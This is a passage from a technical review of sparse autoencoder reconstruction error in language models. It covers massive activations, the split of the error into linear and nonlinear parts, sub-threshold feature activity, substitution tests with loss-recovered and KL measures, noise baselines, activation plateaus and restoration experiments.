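| Gemma 2 9B | 69.3% | 0.067 | 0.217 | 3.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 77.6% | 0.047 | 0.208 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7% | 0.0083 | 0.255 | 31 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.0044 | 0.141 | 32 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.9% | 0.0004 | 0.330 | 891 |

By reported FVU, the SAE for Qwen 2.5 7B is easily the best of the five. By content FVU it is the worst.

The size of the correction depends on which tokens go into the average and how the activations were scaled. Leaving out the first token of each text cuts the dominant share from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B but leaves it at 99.7% in Qwen 2.5 7B. Gao and colleagues scale every activation to length one before encoding it. For the GPT-2 SAEs they released, the ratio is 1.03 on the scaled activations and as high as 10.9 on the original ones. Because of this scaling, their floor for GPT-4 probably needs little correction, but nobody outside OpenAI can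 check. Excluding special tokens, Delisle and Tan found ratios for the Gemma Scope SAEs of 1.25 at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and 1.56 at layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B. The median for the newer Gemma Scope 2 SAEs they tested was 2.1.

The dominant direction also takes up many of the SAE's 64 places. In GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen 2.5 7B, between 1% and 3% of tokens had massive activations. On these tokens, latents that point partly along the dominant direction filled about 63 of the places, leaving almost none for other features. In Qwen, such latents filled an average of 27 places even on ordinary tokens. Delisle and Tan removed the direction before training and added it back to the SAE's output afterwards. This cut the content error by 34% in Qwen and by 1% to 5% in the other models. Some of Qwen's content error was therefore probably activity that the SAE had discarded because latents for the dominant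 direction outranked it. The freed places may not account for the full 34%, because retraining also changed the dictionary.

In their GPT-2 experiments, doubling the number of active latents from 64 to 128 lowered the content error by 24%, while doubling the dictionary from 3,072 to 6,144 latents lowered it by 12%. Using more active latents recovers sub-threshold activity, and enlarging the dictionary recovers missing features. These results don't establish that sub-threshold activity accounts for more of the error than missing features, because 64 extra coefficients will lower the squared error even if some of them fit noise. The comparison cannot show how many of them correspond to real features.

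### Predicting the error from the activation

The size of the error tells us little about what it contains, so Engels and colleagues looked for structure in the error, which they call the dark matter of SAEs. Because a trained SAE always gives the same error for the same activation, a flexible enough predictor could get the error exactly right, and its success would not be evidence of structure. They therefore used only linear predictors, which can only multiply the activation's coordinates by fixed weights and add them up.

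They ran 300 passages of 1,024 tokens from the Pile, a public text collection, through Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They dropped the first 200 positions of each passage because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. This left about 247,000 activations. They fitted each predictor on 150,000 of them and scored it on the other 97,000 by R², the share of the target's variance that the prediction explains. No model's activations had more than 5,000 dimensions, so 150,000 examples left little room for overfitting.

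Engels and colleagues first tried to predict the squared length of the error, a single number per token. A linear probe, which has one weight for each coordinate of the activation, predicted it with an R² between 0.70 and 0.95. The fit was weakest in the first few and last few layers. They also tried simpler predictors, namely the identity of the token, the number of active latents, the length of the activation and the model's own prediction loss. These did much worse in most layers, and token identity beat the probe only in the first few.

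The second target was the whole error vector. The predictor multiplies the activation x by a matrix B and adds a constant. Its R², averaged over the coordinates, ranged from 0.15 to 0.72. The linear error is Bx, and the nonlinear error is the rest of the error vector. The linear share was smaller in wider SAEs and in SAEs with more active latents.

Shrinkage alone could have produced a linear error. If every reconstruction were 10% too short, the error would be a tenth of the activation, and B would only have to multiply x by 0.1. The predicted error would then have a cosine near 1 with x. The cosine was about 0.5, so only about a quarter of the prediction's squared length lay along the activation. This rules out uniform shrinkage as the main explanation. The cosine alone does not rule out shrinkage that affects some latents more than others, as an L1 penalty does, because that error need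 not point along x. But the SAEs in this study use JumpReLU or TopK, which avoid that penalty.

In the third step, Engels and colleagues added the linear prediction to the SAE's reconstruction and measured the fraction of variance that the sum left unexplained. At a fixed L0, this nonlinear FVU was roughly constant in the middle layers as the dictionary grew. In other layers, it fell somewhat as the dictionary grew. It also fell as L0 rose.

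Suppose a small SAE has an FVU of 0.20, half of it linear, and a larger SAE with the same L0 has an FVU of 0.16. If the nonlinear part stays at 0.10, the linear part drops from 0.10 to 0.06, and its share of the error falls from 50% to 38%. In this pattern, added width removes only linear error. Engels and colleagues also extrapolated total FVU to very wide SAEs and found that it levelled off above the nonlinear part. If the trend continues, some linear error will remain at any width.

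The researchers also compared SAEs of different sizes on the same tokens. Multiplying a small SAE's squared error by a single constant predicted a larger SAE's squared error well, though less well the more the two differed in size. Larger SAEs thus mostly have high error on the same tokens as smaller ones. When the researchers split the error on individual tokens into linear and nonlinear parts, the linear part shrank as the SAEs got wider and the nonlinear part hardly changed, as they had found on average.

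### From predictability to causes

Engels and colleagues explain these results by dividing the error into absent features (those missing from the dictionary), a dense component and introduced error. They assume the SAE learns only the most common features.

Features that have no latent in the autoencoder would explain why the length of the error is so predictable. Suppose two perpendicular features have no latents, and their strengths are always 2 and 3 when present. If both are present, the squared error is 4 + 9 = 13. A linear probe with weight 2 along the first feature and weight 3 along the second gives 2·2 + 3·3 = 13. The probe is also exact when only one of the features is present, or neither. If the strengths vary, the prediction is no longer exact, but it can still be good. For a single missing feature whose strength is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, a linear probe explains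 94% of the variance in the squared strength.

Absent features can also explain the linear part of the error vector. If their directions are perpendicular to those of the learned features, a matrix that projects the activation onto the absent directions recovers the absent features' contribution completely. The same is true of a dense component with its own directions. Introduced error depends on thresholds and rankings, so Engels and colleagues assume that no linear map can predict it. They conclude that the linear error comes mostly from absent features and dense components, and that the nonlinear error is mostly introduced error.

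To test this on data whose features were all known, they treated the reconstructions of a 16,000-latent SAE for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B as activations. They then hid some latents to simulate absent features, added Gaussian noise to the input to simulate a dense component, and added Gaussian noise to the output to simulate introduced error. Each estimate correlated mainly with the noise that simulated it. Across noise levels, the estimated dense part had a 0.98 correlation with the input noise and 0.10 with the output noise. The estimated introduced part had a 0.90 correlation with the output noise and 0.14 with the input noise.

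This test supports the method for the three causes it simulated, but it does not show where weak feature activity would end up. The artificial activations were sums of latents that had already passed their thresholds, so they contained none of the sub-threshold activity in the original activations. The simulated introduced error was random noise, whereas setting a reading to zero produces an error that is fully determined by the activation.

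The method failed in another test. Engels and colleagues built each artificial activation from about 100 active features, drawn from a pool of 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions, and simulated the SAE by leaving some features out. With no noise, all the error came from the missing features, so a linear map should have recovered it no matter how many were missing. Instead, the variance explained followed a parabola and was lowest when the simulated SAE left out an intermediate number of features.

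A simple calculation gives the same shape. Suppose the absent features carry a share p of the variance, and that absent and learned features are independent and both spread evenly over all dimensions. Every direction then contains the same mixture of the two, so no projection can separate them. The best linear guess at the error is p times the activation. It explains a share p of the error's variance and leaves p(1 − p) of the total variance unexplained, which is zero when p is 0 or 1 and highest when p is 0.5. At p = 0.2, the linear map recovers only a fifth of the error. The method would classify the rest, 0.16 of the total variance, as nonlinear, although the error consists entirely of missing linear features.

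Engels and colleagues point out that random vectors represent real activations poorly, and their data support this. For one SAE with 16,000 latents at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the linear map explained about half of the error. Comparable SAEs at the next layer have an FVU of about 0.2, so the map would have explained only about 20% if the features were evenly mixed. Part of the real error must therefore lie in directions that the learned latents use less than others. Still, some of the nonlinear error could consist of missing features that share directions with learned ones, so the nonlinear FVU is at best an upper limit on the error the SAE introduces.

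### Weak activity falls on both sides of the split

The model represents weak features as directions, but whether their loss appears in the linear part of the error depends on how often their latents are active. If a feature has a perfect latent and a direction perpendicular to all others, but never reaches its threshold in the text under study, the SAE loses the feature's full strength every time. The error along that direction then equals the activation along it, so a linear map predicts the error perfectly. A feature with no latent gives the same result, so the method cannot distinguish between the two cases.

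Now let the strength be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a threshold of 0.5. The error e equals g when g is below 0.5 and zero when it is above. It rises with the strength of the feature and then drops to nothing, which no straight line can follow. The share that the best line explains is

R² = Cov(g, e)² / (Var(g) · Var(e)) = (−1/48)² / (1/12 · 5/192) = 0.20.

The other 80% counts as nonlinear error, even though the latent is correct and only weak activity is lost. The best-fitting line, 0.25 − 0.25g, falls as g increases, while the true error rises for weak readings. The line therefore predicts the largest error when the feature is absent and the true error is zero.

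The 20% is specific to this threshold. With the same spread of strengths, other thresholds give very different splits.

| Threshold | Share of readings set to zero | Linear share of the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 25% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 20% |
| 0.75 | 75% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 25% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

Real features are absent most of the time, which changes the figures but doesn't fix the method. If the feature is present on only 10% of tokens, and its strength on those tokens is spread evenly between 0 and 1, a threshold of 0.5 gives a linear share of 10%. In a real model, other features could raise this share by helping to predict when the feature is weak, or lower it by overlapping with the feature's direction.

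Sub-threshold activity may therefore account for some of the nonlinear error that Engels and colleagues attribute to the SAE's own mistakes. This would fit their finding that the nonlinear FVU falls as L0 rises, since a higher L0 usually means lower thresholds. A very low L0 also corrupts the latents themselves, which could explain part of the trend.

Predictability also doesn't show whether the model uses what was lost, because R², like the training loss, doesn't account for the later layers. In separate experiments, Engels and colleagues found differences between the two parts of the error when they trained new SAEs on each, and adding either part back to the reconstruction reduced the damage to the model's predictions. The R² values alone could not have shown these results.

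### A smaller error that is less linear

In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) later repeated the analysis with SAEs for a narrow domain, medicine. They trained JumpReLU SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using about 195,000 medical questions and answers (some 50 million tokens), and compared them with Gemma Scope SAEs, which were trained on general text. The medical SAEs explained about 15% to 20% more of the variance at similar L0.

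O'Neill and colleagues then fitted the same probe and linear map for Gemma 2 9B and measured the nonlinear remainder. The medical SAEs had a smaller error than the Gemma Scope SAEs, but linear predictors captured less of its length and direction, and the nonlinear FVU was higher. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that a general SAE leaves out many linear features of medical text, while an SAE trained on such text learns them and leaves a remainder that is harder to capture.

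The first half of that conclusion is plausible, since a narrow domain with uniformly formatted questions has fewer features to cover. But the remaining error could be just the weak activity of features that the SAE has learned correctly. If the general SAE has no latent for the earlier feature with strengths between 0 and 1, the variance of its error is 1/12, or 0.083, all of it linear. If the medical SAE has a perfect latent for that feature with a threshold of 0.5, only activity below 0.5 is left in the error. The variance drops to 0.026, of which 0.021 is nonlinear. The total has then fallen by more than two thirds, the linear share has fallen from 100% to 20%, and the nonlinear part has grown from zero. All three changes match the medical results.

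If this were the only effect, the nonlinear FVU should also rise when a general SAE gets wider, because each new latent would add its own sub-threshold activity. Engels and colleagues found that it stayed flat or fell. Either the effect is small in those SAEs, or another part of the nonlinear error shrinks at about the same rate, for instance because more specific latents produce fewer errors. The error measurements alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

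## Testing whether the model reacts to what is lost

The most direct way to test whether later layers use what an SAE loses is to remove it and run the model. In a substitution test, a researcher replaces the activation at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, runs the remaining layers, and compares the new predictions with the original ones. If the later layers used none of what was removed, the predictions would stay the same. With real SAEs they change, usually for the worse. It is harder to determine how large the change is and what to compare it with.

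### Two measures of the damage

The simplest measure of damage is the rise in the model's cross-entropy loss after substitution. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to a typical probability of 13.5% for the correct token, and a loss of 3 nats to 5%.

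Cross-entropy depends only on the correct token. KL divergence compares the two full distributions:

KL = Σ p(t) · log(p(t) / q(t))

Here p is the original prediction, q is the prediction after substitution, and the sum runs over all tokens t. Suppose the model gives 50% to the correct token, 40% to a second and 10% to a third, and substitution swaps the last two probabilities. The loss does not change, but the KL divergence is 0.42 nats. KL is the stricter test of an explanation because a faithful reconstruction should also preserve the probabilities the model gives to incorrect tokens.

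Loss and KL divergence can move in opposite directions. The reconstructions in *ScopeSAE* (2026) lower the loss below that of the original model, yet at 64 active latents their KL divergence is about 4.5 times that of a TopK SAE. *ScopeSAE* attributes this to the method discarding components that do not help predict the next token, so more probability goes to the correct one. That may be welcome in an application, but for someone who wants to explain the original model, it means that the discarded components did affect its output.

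### Why loss recovered flatters

Many papers turn the rise in loss into a score between 0 and 1, called loss recovered:

loss recovered = 1 − (L_SAE − L_original) / (L_deleted − L_original)

L_deleted is the loss after replacing the activation with zeros. Suppose a model has a loss of 2 nats, which rises to 3 with the SAE and to 13 after deletion. The score is 1 − 1/11, or 91%, even though the SAE severely damages the model, cutting the typical probability of the correct token from 13.5% to 5%.

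The score is high because the denominator is so large. Deleting the residual stream halfway through a model destroys everything the earlier layers computed. Guessing uniformly among the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary gives a loss of only 10.8 nats, so a loss of 13 is worse than guessing at random. SAEBench, a common benchmark for SAEs, still uses deletion as its zero point for both cross-entropy and KL, according to the definitions in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026).

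Replacing activations with their mean gives a milder zero point. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* uses the mean over a batch, partly because a vector of zeros can disrupt how some models encode token positions and so exaggerate the damage from deletion. *SharedSAE* (2026) also measures against the mean. If the mean activation gave a loss of 8 nats in the example, the same SAE would score 83% instead of 91%. Scores with different zero points are therefore not comparable, and a score is hard to interpret without the underlying losses.

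### Translating the loss into compute

Gao and colleagues proposed a different measure, the training compute needed to reach the same loss. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents, the loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss added by deleting those activations. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) suggested that fully mapping a frontier model's concepts might take billions or trillions of latents.

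A simple scaling curve shows how a score of 98% and a drop to 10% of the training compute can describe the same damage. Suppose loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is training compute. A model with a loss of 2 nats would have had a loss of 2.24 with a tenth of the compute. If the deletion loss is 13, an SAE that raises the loss to 2.24 scores 97.8%. The SAE in the earlier example, with a loss of 3 and a score of 91%, would match a model trained with about 1/3,300 of the compute.

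The conversion depends heavily on the scaling curve. With an exponent of −0.1, the last figure would be about 1/58. Few developers publish a scaling curve for their models, so most SAEs have no reliable compute equivalent. A compute equivalent also describes only the loss, so it does not imply that the damaged model has the abilities of a smaller one or has lost 90% of its features.

### Figures from recent SAEs

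High loss-recovered scores are still common. For SAEs with about 64,000 latents on Qwen3-8B, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that loss recovered rose from 98.4% to 98.9% when the training data grew a hundredfold, at an L0 of about 86. If deletion added 11 nats, as in the example, the SAEs would add 0.18 and 0.12 nats, so a gain of only half a percentage point would mean that the larger dataset had removed about a third of the added loss. On the first scaling curve above, with an original loss of 2 nats, the compute equivalent would rise from about 19% to 31%.

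He and colleagues report the rise in loss itself for their Qwen3 SAEs. On Qwen3-1.7B, residual stream SAEs preserved most of the model's performance in the first two layers, did much worse in the next few, and improved again in later layers. Reconstructing attention outputs generally hurt performance more than reconstructing the residual stream.

He and colleagues' comparison of sparsity levels bears more closely on weak activity. Doubling the target L0 from 80 to 160 hardly changed the variance explained, on average across layers, but it generally reduced the damage to the loss. We would expect this if the model used weak activity, since the extra latents add little length to the reconstruction. But they trained a separate SAE for each target, and a sparser SAE may also have learned more corrupted directions, so the improvement could come from better latents as well as from more of them.

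The result also depends on the text used for the test. *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders* tested SAEs for GPT-2 small that were trained only on 128-token passages. Beyond that length, reconstruction error and substitution loss rose sharply, especially in the early layers. Anyone testing these SAEs on long documents would have mistaken this failure to generalise for an effect of the sparsity rule. The study also used Lambada, a benchmark in which the model must supply the last word of a passage. Substitution in layer 10 and in layer 11 gave about the same loss, but the model got fewer answers right with the substitution in layer 11.

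### Comparing the error with random vectors

A rise in loss shows that the model reacts to the error, but any change to an activation might have some effect. In March 2024, Wes Gurnee tested whether SAE errors do more damage than random errors of the same size. The test used residual-stream SAEs for GPT-2 small, with 24,576 latents each, and 2 million tokens of text in passages of 128 tokens. For each activation x, Gurnee measured the distance ε between x and its reconstruction, then picked a random point at the same distance from x, with every direction equally likely.

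Substituting the SAE reconstruction at every token of a passage gave a KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times that of the random point, depending on the layer, and raised cross-entropy 2 to 4 times as much. The whole distribution of KL values was higher, so a few tokens with extreme values did not explain the average. For SAEs trained on attention outputs, the KL ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. A smaller effect is plausible there because the residual stream carries the sum of all earlier layers' outputs, while an attention output comes from one layer.

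Gurnee checked several simple explanations:

- **Length.** To test for shrinkage, Gurnee rescaled the reconstructions to the original length and, separately, shortened the original activations to the length of the reconstructions. Shrinkage did not account for the excess in the residual stream. It accounted for more of the smaller gap in attention outputs.
- **Accumulation.** Errors at neighbouring tokens might resemble each other and add up, while random errors would not. Gurnee therefore replaced a single activation, at position 32. The KL values fell, but the SAE's was still more than twice the random one for that token, and for the next token in every layer except the last.
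- **Luck of the draw.** For single tokens at position 48 in layer 6, Gurnee drew 500 random points each. Many SAE reconstructions did about as much damage as an average random point, and many did far more.

Tokens with a large gap in one layer tended to have large gaps in other layers too, but they were not especially rare. Gurnee concluded that SAEs make systematic errors, and that reducing reconstruction error might not make them more faithful to the model.

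### Why isotropic noise is a mild comparison

The excess could arise even if the error contains nothing special. Activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, and later layers probably respond little to the directions with hardly any variation. Isotropic noise puts much of its length into these directions.

Suppose later layers respond equally to 100 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions and ignore the rest. On average, isotropic noise has 13% of its squared length in those 100 dimensions. An SAE error is left over from real activations, so it might lie entirely within them. For small displacements, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the part that the model responds to. An SAE error entirely within the 100 dimensions would therefore cause about 7.7 times as much KL divergence as isotropic noise of the same length, even if its direction within them were random. This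 mechanism could easily produce ratios of 2.2 to 4.5.

### Activation plateaus

A second reason for caution is the activation plateau, the model's tolerance of small displacements. Stefan Heimersheim measured this near the start of GPT-2 small in a 2024 note. He rotated the activation at the last token of a ten-token input towards random directions, keeping its length fixed. The KL divergence from the original output barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, then rose quickly. When he started from artificial activations, drawn from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real ones, the output began to change at once.

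Rotating a vector by 40 degrees moves it by 68% of its length. An SAE error with 20% of the activation's squared length moves it by 45%. If SAE errors behaved like these random rotations, many would stay on the plateau and do little harm. The comparison is rough because the rotation result comes from an early layer and a ten-token input, while the SAEs come from elsewhere, but it shows why random displacements can look harmless.

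Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus*, traced the effect through GPT-2 Large. They took pairs of prompts that differed only in the last token, moved gradually from one prompt's activation to the other's, and recorded the activations in later layers. For some pairs, the output stayed on a plateau close to the first prompt's output, then switched abruptly to the second's. The plateaus were flatter when more layers lay between the change and the measurement. Holding constant the outputs of the MLP blocks (the feed-forward part of each layer) removed the plateaus, while holding the attention outputs constant had little effect.

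Each layer adds to the flattening, so the same error can do less damage when more layers follow it. A comparison of SAEs at different depths therefore reflects both the quality of the SAEs and the model's tolerance for error at each depth. This tolerance also varies between models. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) found no stable regions in randomly initialised models, and sharper boundaries between regions in larger and more thoroughly trained ones.

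Plateaus fit the idea that networks suppress weak interference, but they do not prove it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim point out that plateaus might instead reflect general robustness acquired in training, or later layers pulling unusual activations back to the region where natural ones lie. Either mechanism could make the model insensitive to random noise even if it still depends on real weak features.

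### A baseline with the right covariance

Heimersheim's note also reported that displacements towards another real activation left the plateau sooner than displacements towards a random one. Heimersheim came to doubt this result after work with Daniel Lee in September 2024. The problem was that a displacement from x towards a target y is y − x, which includes −x and so weakens everything present in the activation while adding something new. The weakening alone can have a large effect.

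Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, replaced it with the difference between two random activations,

d = r₁ − r₂,

where r₁ and r₂ come from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real activations. This direction favours the dimensions in which activations vary and does not include x. They also tried the difference between two real activations from unrelated text. If activations are sums of features, that difference is a mixture of real feature directions, some with a negative sign.

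They then repeated Gurnee's test on about 2 million tokens. SAE errors again did much more damage than isotropic noise of the same length, but most of the excess disappeared when they compared the errors with either new baseline. In layer 6, the reconstructions of SAEs with different L0 values had nearly the same average KL as the covariance-matched noise. Results in other layers varied considerably, and in the forum version of the study Daniel Lee (2024) leaves open whether this is due to the baseline, the SAE or the layers.

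Lee and Heimersheim conclude that SAE errors are no longer "pathologically" damaging. Their result removes the evidence that SAE errors are *unusually* harmful for their size, at least in layer 6, but the errors still damage the model. The new baselines, one of which consists of real activations, do substantial damage themselves, so an error that hurts the model as much as a random mixture of its features is not harmless.

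The new baseline may also be too severe. An SAE reconstructs the directions of greatest variance best, so its error should be spread more evenly across directions than the activations. Noise with the covariance of the activations therefore has a larger share of its norm in those high-variance directions than a real SAE error does. If the model is most sensitive to those directions, the noise does extra damage, which hides any excess damage from the SAE error. The massive activations in GPT-2 are an extreme case, since a single direction can hold most of the variance but almost none of the error.

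Later layers also respond to structure that a covariance matrix leaves out. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, compared real activations with normally distributed ones that had the same mean and covariance. In many layers, the next block of the network lengthened real activations moderately and shortened the artificial ones. At the best layer, the change in length alone ranked a real activation above an artificial one in 96.5% of pairs for Qwen, 98.3% for Llama and 99.7% for OLMo. This does not overturn Lee and Heimersheim's finding, because they added an artificial displacement to a real activation instead of testing wholly artificial ones.

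### Errors of equal length can differ in effect

Lee and Heimersheim also scaled each error to a range of lengths while keeping its direction. Among ordinary SAEs, those with a lower L0 had errors that changed the output more at equal length. This may be because a sparser SAE discards stronger features, so more of its error lies along single directions that the model responds to. It may instead be because these errors line up better with the directions in which activations vary most. The experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

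End-to-end SAEs, which are trained to minimise the change in the model's predictions instead of the squared distance, behaved differently. Their errors had little effect on the output up to a length of about 50, after which the KL rose steeply. For comparison, two real activations in that layer are about 82 apart on average. An SAE can therefore lose much of the activation with little effect on the output, provided that training selects what is lost by that effect, which the usual training loss does not do.

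### Activations built from latents alone

Another way to test whether an SAE captures what matters is to build activations from its latents and check whether the model responds to them as it does to real ones. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) built them in three ways. The crudest method picked latents at random. The "baseline" method took the active latents of a real activation and replaced each with another that fires about equally often. The "structured" method also matched how closely each latent's direction aligns with that of the strongest latent. All three kept the activation strengths of the original latents.

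Giglemiani and colleagues then pushed 1,000 real activations towards each kind of target and recorded the distance at which the final layer changed fastest. Activations at this point in GPT-2 small typically have a length of 56.

| Target of the push | Average distance at fastest change |
|---|---|
| Another real activation | 20.6 |
| Structured synthetic | 21.7 |
| Baseline synthetic | 24.8 |
| Random, matched mean and covariance | 26.2 |

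The structured targets came close to the real ones, so the choice of latents matters, not only their number and strength. Every push in the table contains the negative of the original activation. This may affect the distances, but it does not by itself explain the differences between the rows.

The second experiment started from the synthetic activations and pushed them in random directions. Their plateaus were less pronounced than those of real activations, even with the structured recipe. Giglemiani and colleagues found that the SAE's reconstruction error, which the synthetic activations lack because they contain only active latents, contributed minimally to this difference. The synthetic activations more likely lack the right combination of latents, so their weaker plateaus are poor evidence that sub-threshold activity matters.

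### What a large reaction can establish

Despite the dispute over baselines, substituting the SAE's reconstruction does change the model's predictions. For GPT-4, it made them as much worse as cutting the training compute by 90% would. The model therefore reacts to what its SAE loses or adds, but substitution introduces the whole error, not only the loss of weak activity.

Plateaus make it even harder to assign the damage to one part of the error. In the earlier example of a five-part error, the squared lengths added up to 1.14, of which sub-threshold activity contributed 0.16. The whole error therefore has a length of 1.07. If the plateau ends at a length of 1 in every direction, this error crosses the edge and changes the output. Removing the sub-threshold activity, the missing feature or the dense component would bring the error back inside the edge, although none of the three would cross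 it alone. For example, the error without the sub-threshold activity has a length of 0.99, which would make the weak activity seem responsible if it were the only part tested.

A small reaction is easier to interpret than a large one. If the KL divergence is close to zero on the text that matters, later layers make little use of anything in the error there, including weak features. But the same features might still matter on other text, and the effects of two parts of the error could cancel out.

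### Choosing a baseline

For a given model and SAE, the following order avoids most of the problems above.

1. Report the original loss, the loss after substitution and the KL divergence, all on text no longer than the SAE's training passages. If a score is needed, compute it against the mean activation and give that loss as well.
2. Treat tokens with massive activations separately, and leave them out when estimating means and covariances.
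3. Rescale the reconstruction to the original length and run the test again. If most of the damage disappears, the cause is length and not lost features.
4. Compare the error with isotropic noise, with covariance-matched noise and with the difference between two real activations, all scaled to the length of the error. Isotropic noise serves only as a lower bound.
5. Add the SAE's error from an unrelated token, scaled to the same length. This keeps the typical directions of the errors and breaks their connection with the current text. If the token's own error does clearly more damage, the excess depends on what the SAE lost or added on that particular token.
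6. Give every baseline the same component along the original activation. Leaving something out moves an activation partly towards zero: if the error is perpendicular to the reconstruction and has 20% of the squared length, its cosine with the activation is 0.45. Random differences have no such component on average.
7. Draw many random vectors for each token, and compare distributions layer by layer. Replace one token at a time as well as all of them, since errors can accumulate across a passage, just as they can when SAEs replace several layers at once.

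## Restoring discarded components and measuring what returns

Substituting a reconstruction for the original activations introduces the whole error at once. A restoration experiment puts back one part of the error and measures how much of the damage disappears, so it comes closer to showing which part caused the damage. Researchers have corrected the values of active latents, swapped some active latents for others, and added pieces of the error vector back to the reconstruction. None of these experiments restores only the weak readings, but they show how much of the damage has other causes.

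### Correcting the active latents

The simplest restoration keeps the same latents active and corrects their values. An early test used SAEs trained with an L1 penalty on all six layers of Pythia-70m. In every layer but the last, their reconstructions were on average less than 90% as long as the original activations. The test added a scale factor for each latent between the encoder and the decoder, and trained these factors without a sparsity penalty. Averaged over the layers, the scale factors alone removed 6% of the squared error and 16% of the perplexity gap. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and the gap is how much it rises when the reconstructions replace the original activations. Training the decoder as well raised these reductions to 8.8% and 24%. Training the original SAEs for longer changed almost nothing, so the extra training does not explain the gain.

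Weakly active latents needed the largest corrections, as the simple theory of shrinkage predicts. Latents that fire often also needed larger corrections, which the theory did not predict.

Rescaling can't restore a latent that the SAE has set to zero, because any multiple of zero is zero. Retraining the decoder doesn't help directly either, since the SAE multiplies the latent's direction by the same zero. The decoder can restore lost activity only indirectly, by mixing part of a zeroed feature into the direction of a latent that is still active. Some of the extra gain from retraining the decoder may have come from this.

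In layer 6, retraining the decoder removed 12% of the squared error. General shrinkage cannot explain that gain, because the reconstructions already had 99.5% of the original length. In layer 1, retraining removed only 3% of the squared error, yet the loss fell by about 0.18 nats in both layers. The share of the error that a correction removes is therefore a poor predictor of its effect on the model.

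Three other variants of the test also trained the encoder's biases, and one trained its weights too. Without a sparsity penalty, all three made far more latents active. Training only the scale factors and encoder biases is close to lowering the thresholds of a fixed dictionary, which is what testing weak readings requires. But the researchers left these variants out of their main comparison because they wanted to keep the SAEs sparse.

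### Learning the activation function

A more flexible correction would be to learn during training which readings to let through. In *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026) replace the fixed activation function with a ratio of two polynomials, then set negative outputs to zero. All latents share this function. They start from a released SAE, copy its behaviour as closely as possible, and then train all the weights along with the polynomials.

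The learned function could keep weak readings, because the point at which its output rises above zero isn't fixed. But Yin and colleagues hold L0 at the original SAE's value, so for every reading the function restores, it must on average remove another. The table shows their results for three SAEs with 4,096 latents each, at layer 8 of Pythia-160m.

| Original SAE | L0 | Squared error (× 100), before and after | Added loss in nats, before and after |
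|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 122 | 2.60, 1.69 | 0.404, 0.187 |
| JumpReLU | 155 | 1.34, 1.31 | 0.116, 0.116 |
| TopK | 160 | 1.30, 1.24 | 0.125, 0.105 |

The ReLU SAE improved most. When Yin and colleagues repeated the same training with the activation function frozen, its squared error fell only to 2.54 and its added loss to 0.358, so most of the gain came from the new function. That function jumps upwards just above zero, which raises small positive readings and reverses shrinkage. In another comparison, the retrained SAE matched the original's error with about half as many active latents. Retraining can therefore remove much of the damage from an L1-trained SAE without increasing the number of active latents.

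For the JumpReLU SAE, the same procedure left the added loss unchanged. Its active latents were already close to the right size, so the added loss must have other causes, and lost weak activity could still be one of them.

The method may readmit some silent latents. In the ReLU SAE, the share of latents that fired at least once on the test text rose from 76% to almost 100%. But training also changed the encoder and decoder, so these latents may no longer stand for what they did before. Yin and colleagues also retrained one SAE to several values of L0, and that experiment has the same problem. A higher L0 lets in more readings, but the retraining also changes the dictionary.

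### A better choice of latents at the same budget

An SAE that limits the number of active latents can also lose a weak feature because it keeps a latent whose feature is absent. Suppose an activation contains feature A at strength 1 and feature B at strength 0.4, with perpendicular directions. A third latent, C, overlaps with A by 0.6 and is perpendicular to B. If the encoder only measures each latent's overlap with the activation, the readings are 1 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.6 for C. A TopK SAE with k = 2 keeps A and C, although C's feature is absent. The squared error is 0.52, of which 0.16 comes from losing B and 0.36 from adding C.

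Gradient pursuit avoids this mistake by selecting latents one at a time. It picks the latent whose direction best matches the activation, adjusts the values of the latents chosen so far, and then repeats the search on what is left. In the example, only B remains after accounting for A, so the algorithm picks B and the error falls to zero.

Engels and colleagues tried this on SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B with about 60 active latents per token. They kept the decoder fixed and let the algorithm use as many latents on each token as the encoder had. The fraction of variance unexplained fell by 3% to 5%, and the nonlinear part of the error hardly changed. They suspect that the algorithm mostly corrected easy errors such as shrinkage.

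Trained encoders therefore seem to make few mistakes as obvious as the one in the example, although a greedy search can miss the best combination. The experiment provides little evidence about weak features outside the budget, because gradient pursuit can restore one only by dropping another feature.

There is better evidence that the budget itself matters. Delisle and Tan handled the direction with massive activations separately, which freed places in the budget for other latents. The loss caused by substitution then fell by 44% in Qwen 2.5 7B, from 0.115 to 0.065 nats, and by between 0.6% and 10.6% in the eight other models they tested. In Qwen, latents for that direction had taken up many places even on ordinary tokens, so we would expect a larger gain there if the freed places went to weaker features that the model uses. But retraining the dictionary and restoring the dominant direction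 exactly could each have lowered the loss without any contribution from weak features.

### Adding back parts of the error

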